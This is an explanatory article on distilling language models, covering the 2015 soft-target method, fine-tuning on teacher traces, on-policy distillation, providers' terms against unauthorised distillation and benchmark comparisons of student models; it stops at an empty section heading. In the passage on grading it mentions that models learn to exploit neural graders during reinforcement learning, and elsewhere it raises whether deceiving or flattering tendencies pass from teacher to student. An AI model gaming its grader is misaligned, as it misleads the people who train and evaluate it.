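# Distillation of frontier AI models: how training on their outputs spreads capabilities and dispositions

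## What distillation is and who uses it

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. Researchers at Google named the method in 2015, when they wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow model to a small, fast one. AI companies now routinely do this with their own models.

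Distillation has become a political subject because the teacher and student models can belong to different companies. A developer whose models trail the strongest ones available can question a rival's model, collect the answers and train on them. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published reports by April 2026 of outsiders, mainly Chinese firms, doing this against their wishes.

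### The stages of training

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the kettle is on the", a decent model might give "stove" 60%, "hob" 20%, "counter" 5% and "giraffe" almost 0%. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts.

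Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over trillions of words, including much of the public internet. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this many times teaches the model a lot of grammar, facts and patterns. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

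Post-training supplies that habit and much else. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies two post-training techniques as the most important for distillation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gathers high-quality example responses and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead makes its own attempts at a hard problem. An automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the correct one or running code, identifies the attempts that worked, and training makes the steps behind them more likely. Doing SFT first helps because the model can then solve more of the RLVR problems and so has more successes to learn from.

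Models that have learned to reason at length write out their working before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. These traces are valuable training material, and several developers hide them from users.

Outsiders can access a finished model in two main ways. Most of the strongest models run on the provider's own servers, and customers' programs exchange text with them through an application programming interface (API) without getting access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further. A distiller can therefore see more of an open-weight teacher model than of one available only through an API.

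### The 2015 method

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) starts from the observation that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only the word "BMW". A student model trained on all of the teacher model's probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets, also learns that cars are more like trucks than like vegetables.

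The difficulty is that these revealing probabilities are often minute, perhaps one in a million against one in a billion, and numbers that small hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by flattening the list. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. If two options' scores differ by 10, the better one is about 22,000 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 1, but only 1.6 times as probable at a temperature of 20. The weaker option's probability is then large enough to noticeably affect the student's training. Teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student returns to 1 afterwards.

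Hinton and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because it had learned to treat 3 as an unlikely answer for any image. After the researchers corrected that one bias, it misread 14, though this figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the size of the correction by looking at test performance. The student could still recognise a digit it had never seen, and it can only have learned this from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

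The speech experiment was closer to a commercial product. The team trained ten copies of a model resembling the one behind Android voice search. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy on short frames of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student the size of one copy reached 60.8%. The student and the ten-model group both got 10.7% of words wrong, a measure users would notice, compared with 10.9% for one ordinary model.

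Google was interested in distillation because running a group of models for millions of users is expensive. Jeff Dean, now the company's chief AI scientist, recalled in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that the idea came out of work on a huge image collection. His team had found that about 50 specialist models did better together than one generalist, but serving 50 models was impractical. Compressing a group of models into one was an older idea, and the 2015 paper credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that it worked.

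The method carried over easily to language models because they are also classifiers, choosing among tokens. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes an open-weight family in which Google trained smaller models to match the probability that a larger one gave to each token in its context. Google trained the smaller models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), those of "Flash size and below", in the same way. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take enormous space, so Google kept a shortened list and judged the gain in quality worth the storage it still required.

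When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, the project's leaders, including Dean and Oriol Vinyals, said that distillation still roughly followed the original paper's procedure but was simpler, with one very good teacher instead of 50 (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*). Dean told Latent Space that for several generations each new Flash had equalled or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model. This is a developer's account of its own products, and distillation was not the only thing that improved between generations. Dean also pointed out that Google needs the frontier model first, because without it there is nothing to distil.

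### Training on text that a stronger model wrote

Google can read its own models' probabilities, but API customers generally get only the text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the technical form of distillation is not possible through these services because they do not return the necessary information. In the kettle example, the student would be trained on the word "stove" without any information about how probable "hob" was.

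In most current discussion, distillation has the looser meaning of prompting a stronger model, saving what it writes and training another model to reproduce it, usually by SFT. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is the better name. Toner also distinguishes today's practice from the 2015 one, and describes the current practice as a way to produce training data in bulk at a time when good data is a main constraint on progress. Text holds less information per token than a full list of probabilities, but the developer can choose the subject, ask for as much text as the budget allows and, where the teacher shows its reasoning, collect whole worked solutions that few people would write down.

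CNAS extends the term further, to cover using a stronger model to clean a training set or to grade another model's attempts during RLVR. The teacher's judgement still shapes the student through grades, which are also outputs. But the student isn't copying the teacher's sentences, so there is less reason to expect it to sound or behave like the teacher. Counts of "distillation" traffic can mix these uses together.

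Distillation in this looser sense is widespread. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI has sold tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models, according to CNAS. The Allen Institute distilled from other models to build Olmo 3, an open model. Lambert, who worked on it, writes in Interconnects that the team used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data, and that its SFT set contained 20 billion tokens. He considers synthetic data arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day. Academics also distil commercial models, and Toner reports that people in the field largely accept this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

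### What makes distillation unauthorised

The training procedure is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed to it. Providers' terms of service limit permission to distill by purpose and by access.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers gives them ownership of the model's output but forbids using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. Its two exceptions allow customers to train models that classify or organise data, provided they keep them in-house, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. OpenAI's consumer terms, such as its *Europe Terms of Use*, contain the same ban on competing models, as do Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

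Anthropic's rules are similar but less clear. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page for users of its Claude models, allows customers to train tools for jobs such as sentiment analysis, summarising and search, but not general-purpose chatbots. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which, read literally, would cover many of the permitted tools, so a developer with a borderline project would have to ask Anthropic. The company's consumer terms are stricter in their wording and give the training of any AI model as an example of forbidden competition.

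Providers' terms limit who can connect and how. OpenAI prohibits using its services from outside its supported countries, buying or selling API keys (the credentials that identify a paying customer) and evading usage limits. Google restricts its API to available regions. A company can therefore breach the terms without training anything, by connecting from an unsupported country through somebody else's account. A start-up in California with a properly registered account also breaches them if it trains a rival chatbot on the model's answers.

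Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. The accusing companies and their supporters prefer "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation". CNAS reserves the second term for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so the Californian start-up would fall outside it. Unauthorised distillation differs from stealing a model. Toner notes that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who copied that file would have the whole model at once, whereas a distiller gets only answers and still needs a model of its own to train on them.

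For years hardly anyone enforced the rules. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and builders of open models worried a good deal about the ban on competing models in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024, and no provider had taken action against the smaller developers. The ban was already in place when the large American companies began naming Chinese firms.

Two questions of fact underlie the argument over permission. One is whether distillation spreads capability cheaply. CNAS believes it lets followers make larger gains at each step than they could alone, and calls the evidence sufficient for governments to act. Toner finds that public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and doubts it is the main reason they keep up. Lambert agrees that distillation helps but would not call it crucial.

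A student model may also acquire its teacher's dispositions, which are stable tendencies in behavior such as refusing certain requests, flattering the user or deceiving. Anthropic justifies its restrictions partly by saying that models trained on Claude's outputs "won't have our safety measures", which assumes that abilities pass to the student and safeguards do not. The 2015 experiment with the missing 3s is a reason not to take this for granted, because the student learned to recognize 3s from its teacher even though its own training images included none. If dispositions do pass to students, models from unrelated companies could share the same faults.

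## How a student model is trained on a teacher's outputs

To distil a language model, a developer chooses prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Reinforcement learning often follows. The fine-tuning is fairly routine, so developers' methods differ mainly in how they build the dataset.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find a good public dataset for teaching small models to reason. At each step they built several datasets of 31,600 examples using different methods, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each, and kept the method that gave the best average score on eight tests of maths, code and science.

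### Choosing prompts

Prompts can come from people, for instance on programming forums, or from a language model that invents questions or extracts them from documents. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science. The choice of source made a large difference, with the best code source producing an average score 17 points higher than the worst. But neither human-written nor model-written questions were consistently better. One of the best science sources was a set of questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks.

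Adding more sources of questions for variety mostly made the students worse. A student trained on code questions from the two best sources scored about five points higher than one trained on questions from the best 16. Selecting hard questions helped. For code, a small commercial model rated each question's difficulty and the team kept the hardest. For maths and science, a model answered every question and the team kept those with the longest answers.

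*s1* (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and kept only 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety of subject. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on these took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full set. Training on 1,000 examples picked from the full set at random, or for variety alone, produced a much worse model.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that suitable prompts are now often harder to get than answers. This is especially true of prompts that come with a working environment, such as a codebase with tests, which the developer can reuse for reinforcement learning.

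### Sampling answers and discarding some

A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a teacher given the same question twice will usually write two different solutions. Guha and colleagues therefore collected 16 answers to each question, which worked about as well as collecting one answer to each of many more questions. Their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples (850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science), from roughly 75,000 questions with 16 answers each. They removed exact duplicates among the maths and science questions but left them in for code, because removing them made no consistent difference.

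The usual next step is rejection sampling, or drawing several answers and keeping only the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a partly trained version of R1, its open-weight reasoning model, to sample several answers to each reasoning problem, then kept those that passed a check. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, for a total of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. It used this set to train R1 and then to fine-tune smaller open-weight models, which became the "R1 distilled" models. These students trained on the data for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning.

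Discarding wrong answers is less clearly worthwhile. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. In maths, no filter did better than picking 31,600 answers at random, and having a GPT model verify the answers did slightly worse. Some filters did a little better than random in code and science, but not by enough to justify losing the data, so they left answer filtering out of the final recipe.

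*RARE* (2025), which distils answers to specialist questions in fields such as medicine and law, suggests the opposite. It let the teacher try each question up to eight times until it got the answer right, and students trained on the results improved on nearly every test. The difference may arise because a long mathematical trace that ends in a wrong number can still contain thousands of tokens of sound working, whereas a student can learn little from a short medical answer that is wrong.

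### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Training lowers a number known as the loss. In SFT, the loss for a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the student gives to the teacher's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the student's probability and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the student already gives it a probability of 99%, but it adds 4.6 if the student gives it 1%. The biggest corrections therefore come where the teacher's text differs from what the student would probably have written.

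The 2015 method compares whole lists of probabilities. Hinton and colleagues combined two terms, which for a single prediction come to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2015} = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \lambda \log q_c^{(1)}$$

The teacher's probabilities are $p$, the student's are $q$, and the superscript gives the temperature. The first term is lowest when the student matches the teacher's softened probabilities. The second is the ordinary loss on the correct answer $c$, and the best results came from giving it a fairly small weight $\lambda$. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student by a factor of about $T^2$, and multiplying the term by $T^2$ restores it.

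An example with a three-token vocabulary shows what the teacher's full list of probabilities adds. Suppose the text so far is "the kettle is on the", the temperature is 1, and the student gives "giraffe" far too high a probability. For each token, training moves the student's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. If the developer has only the teacher's text, and the teacher happened to write "stove", the target is 1 for "stove" and 0 for the other two tokens.

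| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the sampled token "stove" | Push from all three probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| hob | 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.09 |
| giraffe | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.39 |

SFT on the sampled token lowers the student's probability for "hob", even though that probability was already too low. This happens because SFT treats "hob" and "giraffe" alike, as words the teacher did not write. Training on the teacher's full list of probabilities raises the student's probability for "hob" and lowers it for "giraffe".

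Over many samples the difference averages out. If the teacher completed this sentence 100 times, it would write "stove" about 70 times, "hob" 29 times and "giraffe" once, and the average push would match the last column of the table. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanatory article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, likewise explains that training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the full probabilities. Sampled text is noisier, though, and this matters in practice because long answers soon diverge and the student rarely sees exactly the same opening twice.

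### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

In RLVR the student learns from its own attempts at problems. DeepSeek's version samples 16 attempts at each question and gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. It then computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that question.

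A modest amount of distilled data can make a large difference to later reinforcement learning by taking a student from no successes in 16 attempts to one. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly serves as this kind of "cold start" and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He also argues that the cold start is optional. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and its score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which is partly why DeepSeek added fine-tuning for R1. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can start without a teacher's traces, though a small or weak one might not.

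*Olmo 3* (2025) publicly documents a full training sequence. The Allen Institute took many of its prompts from OpenThoughts3 and another public collection, SYNTHETIC-2, filtered them heavily and used model-written reasoning traces for SFT. It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. RLVR came last and worked better after DPO than directly after SFT. When the team extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RLVR from 750 steps to 2,300, scores in maths and instruction-following were still rising when the computing budget ran out.

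A teacher cannot do this last stage for the student. Lambert points out in Interconnects that reinforcement learning has to use text the student generates itself, and that generating this text takes up most of the compute.

### On-policy distillation

SFT on a teacher's answers has a weakness that grows with the length of the answers. During training the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation its training examples don't cover. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the problem to older work on imitation learning. If an imitator makes errors at a small rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its expert visits, its total error over $n$ steps can in the worst case grow as $\epsilon n^2$, which is a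 serious concern for a trace of 5,000 tokens.

On-policy distillation deals with it by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. The steps, as Thinking Machines Lab describes them, are:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes the same answer once and returns its own probability for each of those tokens.
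3. Each token gets a score, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In the kettle example, a student that wrote "giraffe" would get a score of $\log 0.01 - \log 0.40 = -3.69$. "Stove" would get +0.56 and "hob" +0.37. Averaged over everything the student might write at that point, the procedure lowers the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

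$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. It is called "reverse" because the sum is weighted by the student's probabilities $q$, whereas the forward version is weighted by the teacher's. The 2015 loss equals the forward divergence plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. The choice between forward and reverse matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher fully. As Song and Zheng explain, forward divergence penalises a student for missing any of the teacher's alternatives, so the student tends to spread its probability across all of them. Reverse divergence penalises it for writing things that the teacher finds improbable, so it tends to settle on one good option.

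Scoring every token gives the student much more feedback than a single score at the end. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooks that the ice melts. The tokens that begin the misguided phrases get the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer gets hardly any penalty, because the teacher gives it a high probability after all that arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported better results from on-policy distillation than from reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the GPU hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo and the GLM-5 model have also adopted on-policy distillation.

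The method can only adjust what the student already writes. If the student gave "hob" a probability of one in a billion, it would almost never write the word for the teacher to score. This is one reason SFT usually comes first. The teacher's scores are also noisy. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) ran huge numbers of continuations from individual points in small students' answers to find which next tokens led to correct results. They then checked whether the teacher's scores favored the same tokens. Agreement was low throughout, but clearly higher on attempts that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one. Some of the disagreement between teacher and student was only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

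The main practical restriction is that the teacher has to return probabilities for text that another model wrote. A developer can get these from its own models or from an open-weight model running on its own machines, but not from most commercial APIs. At least in the standard version, comparing full lists of probabilities also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Song and Zheng describe substitutes for teachers that return only text, such as turning the differences between teacher and student answers into a scoring rubric. These substitutes give one score for a whole response, so they lose most of the token-by-token detail.

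### Several teachers at once

By 2026 several developers were using on-policy distillation to combine their own specialist models. Reinforcement learning on one skill can damage another, and training on all skills together tends to leave the model slightly worse than a specialist in each field. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following, then distilling them into one student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with twelve specialists. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents Xiaomi's version as a new approach to post-training.

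*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares Xiaomi's method with the alternatives. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on a broad dataset, then used reinforcement learning to train three copies as specialists in maths, instruction-following and software engineering. The student started from the same fine-tuned model. It wrote an answer to each prompt, and the specialist for that subject scored it. On a scale where 0 is the starting student and 1 is the specialists' level, the student reached 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all three subjects together reached 0.88, SFT on the specialists' answers 0.82, and reinforcement learning on one subject after another 0.78. Averaging the specialists' weights reached 0.33, and a more careful way of merging them reached 0.86.

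Developers disagree about how much of each teacher's list of token probabilities they need. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the entire vocabulary because it considers single-token scores too noisy, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). This is resource-intensive because the system has to keep swapping large teachers in and out of GPU memory. Ma and colleagues found that single-token scores worked slightly better than the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, at least when teacher and student had a common origin.

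In these pipelines, the teachers in the last stage are the developer's own models, so a rival's closed model can only have contributed earlier. The rival's model used in those earlier stages can also be open-weight. Ma and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to build their instruction-following data for SFT.

### Writing prompts, cleaning data and grading

A strong model can also help train a student without writing the text that the student learns to reproduce. It can write questions, as in several OpenThoughts sources, or tests. DeepSeek prompted a model to write programs that generate large and awkward test inputs, which expose code that is wrong or too slow. A strong model can clean data too. CNAS's examples range from removing junk before pre-training to catching subtle reasoning errors before SFT.

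Grading during reinforcement learning is the disputed use. CNAS argues that harder tasks need better graders. A simple program can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether another model has translated an entire codebase into a new language without breaking a feature. On this view, a lagging developer that uses an American frontier model as its grader gets a better grader than it could supply itself.

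Lambert disagrees with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation was happening during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert argues that grading in reinforcement learning is messy, would not help that much, and would be too expensive with the strongest models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against rubrics, but it counted only about 150,000 exchanges across all of DeepSeek's uses. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Even if every exchange had graded one attempt, they would have covered roughly 300 steps.

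DeepSeek's published recipe gives Lambert some support. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules and avoided neural graders for reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit them. When it later needed a judge for some of the R1 data, it used its own DeepSeek-V3 and supplied the correct answer for comparison, which makes grading much easier. This evidence covers only problems with known answers, so CNAS's example, which has no answer key, is harder to dismiss. Neither side cites a training run repeated with a stronger and a weaker grader, so it is unknown how much a stronger grader helps on long, open-ended tasks.

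### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

The most capable teacher does not always produce the best student. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers. DeepSeek-R1 outscored Alibaba's much smaller QwQ-32B on several tests, by 23 points on one set of science and maths problems. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored higher on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points when the teacher supplied code answers and 2.6 when it supplied maths answers. A student trained on code answers from the third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 0.5 on the code tests, compared with 29.5 for QwQ-32B's student.

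The student's capacity is part of the explanation. Song and Zheng describe a study of distillation during pre-training. It found that if the student's size and the amount of data are fixed, better teachers help up to a point and then start to hurt. More training data moves that point. The study used ordinary web text, so its exact curves may not apply to reasoning traces.

The fit between teacher and student also matters. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths, and changing nothing else. The divergence between teacher and student started about five times as large (0.19 against 0.04), because the new teacher did not descend from the same fine-tuned model as the student. The student scored 46% on the 2025 AIME, down from 51% with the specialist and about the same as before any distillation. With the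 version that uses the 64 most likely tokens, training broke down after about 18 steps and the score dropped below 1%.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that teacher and student need "compatible thinking patterns", but also that the teacher must offer abilities the student has not already met in training. Distillation from a larger model in the same family can therefore fail, because that model may score higher than the student and still have little new to teach it. Thinking Machines Lab used an 8-billion-parameter teacher instead of the 32-billion-parameter one it had planned on, because the smaller model worked slightly better.

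Developers therefore have to find a good teacher by trial and error. The Allen Institute tried several open and closed models to write exercises about long documents and chose its own older OLMo 2. Lambert says the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams have both struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He takes this as a reason to doubt that followers depend on the latest closed models. The OpenThoughts comparison can't settle whether they do, because all three of its teachers were open-weight models with visible reasoning.

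## Which abilities pass to the student

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the resulting models nearly equalled ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations and answers found online.

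Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the imitator also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA model and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. One imitator, asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, gave a confident, bulleted answer that was completely wrong.

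Training on a narrow task worked better. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. It scored 15% after training on the broad set of conversations, and 27% after training instead on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, which scored 31%. A set that small can't have contained many of the test's answers, so it probably taught the model to give short answers from what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the model gained in pre-training, and that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data.

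This finding is now out of date. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 showed little of the reasoning behind them, so a student learned to state conclusions that it couldn't have reached itself. A reasoning trace shows the small steps that lead to a conclusion, and a student can take similar steps on a new problem. Base models are also much stronger than LLaMA was, so fine-tuning has more ability to draw out.

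### The R1 students

The clearest evidence of the change comes from the R1 distilled models, which DeepSeek trained by SFT alone. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, mostly easier than those in AIME. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. LiveCodeBench has problems from programming contests.

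| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
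| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a third of its score on AIME, and it does little better than guessing on GPQA. It scores higher than GPT-4o, a much larger general model from the previous year, on both maths tests but lower on science and code. Skill at school mathematics evidently fits into a small model more easily than scientific knowledge does.

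Some of these differences are too small to interpret. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% for single runs of the 32-billion-parameter student on the 2024 problems. The ranking of the three largest students on AIME therefore means little, but the drop to the 1.5-billion-parameter student is far too large to be noise.

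Results from later contests rule out a more serious worry, that the students scored well mainly because they had seen the test problems, or similar ones, during training. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter student solved 43% of the 2026 AIME problems, which did not exist when DeepSeek released it. Its base model solved 0.2%. A score that close to zero suggests that the base model often failed to give an answer in the required form, so the gain in mathematical ability is probably smaller than the difference between the two scores.

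### Imitation compared with practice

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could have learned as much without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on maths, code and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled student of the same size scored higher than this model on all four, with the largest gap, 26 points, on AIME.

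Smaller models had more trouble learning by trial and error. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter maths model reached 22.3%, while a distilled student of the same size, built on a newer base model, reached 55.5%.

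The distilled student's advantage does not seem to need a huge dataset. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) studies the same comparison using only R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems. About 15% of those answers were wrong and were left in. The researchers attribute the student's advantage to more flexible reasoning.

However, the comparison includes only the student's training. R1's traces were good because DeepSeek had already trained a far larger model with reinforcement learning, and a developer with no stronger model to copy cannot take this shortcut. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

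### Traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini

R1 is an open-weight teacher that shows its reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also tested commercial teachers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the results with training on the questions and final answers alone. They tested the student on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, and MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. In their main experiments, they trained the same student on the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter model that had itself been distilled from R1.

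| Training data for Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B traces | about 57% | 15.2% |

Training on the commercial traces instead of final answers alone added about 50 points on GSM8K but only 1 to 5 on MATH. The most likely reason is that the two benchmarks contain different kinds of problems. A typical GSM8K question takes a few steps of simple arithmetic. A student trained only on final answers has to produce the number immediately, while one trained on traces writes out the intermediate results. Since a model of this size can already do each step, writing them out is most of what it needs. A MATH problem often depends on choosing the right theorem or trick, and a few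 thousand worked solutions may teach a small model what such a solution looks like without teaching it how to find one.

The set-up probably also lowered the MATH scores. Allouah and colleagues limited teachers' answers to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments. Under that limit, the 7-billion-parameter teacher solved 62% of its MATH problems, whereas DeepSeek had measured 93% for the same model on MATH-500, so many of its solutions were probably cut short. If the limit also applied to the commercial models, their traces may also have been cut short. A small model can learn this material. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 84% of MATH-500, though it started from a base model specialised in maths and trained on far more examples, which were also longer.

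Here, a free 7-billion-parameter model taught the student about as well as the commercial ones did, which suggests that the student and the training set-up limited the results, rather than the choice of teacher. Other comparisons of teachers conflict with each other. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that R1's traces taught students better than QwQ's, the reverse of the OpenThoughts result, and attributed the difference to the variety of approaches within a trace. It also found that Qwen models gained more than Llama models from the same QwQ data, so a ranking of teachers for one student may not hold for another.

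### How a student's capacity limits it

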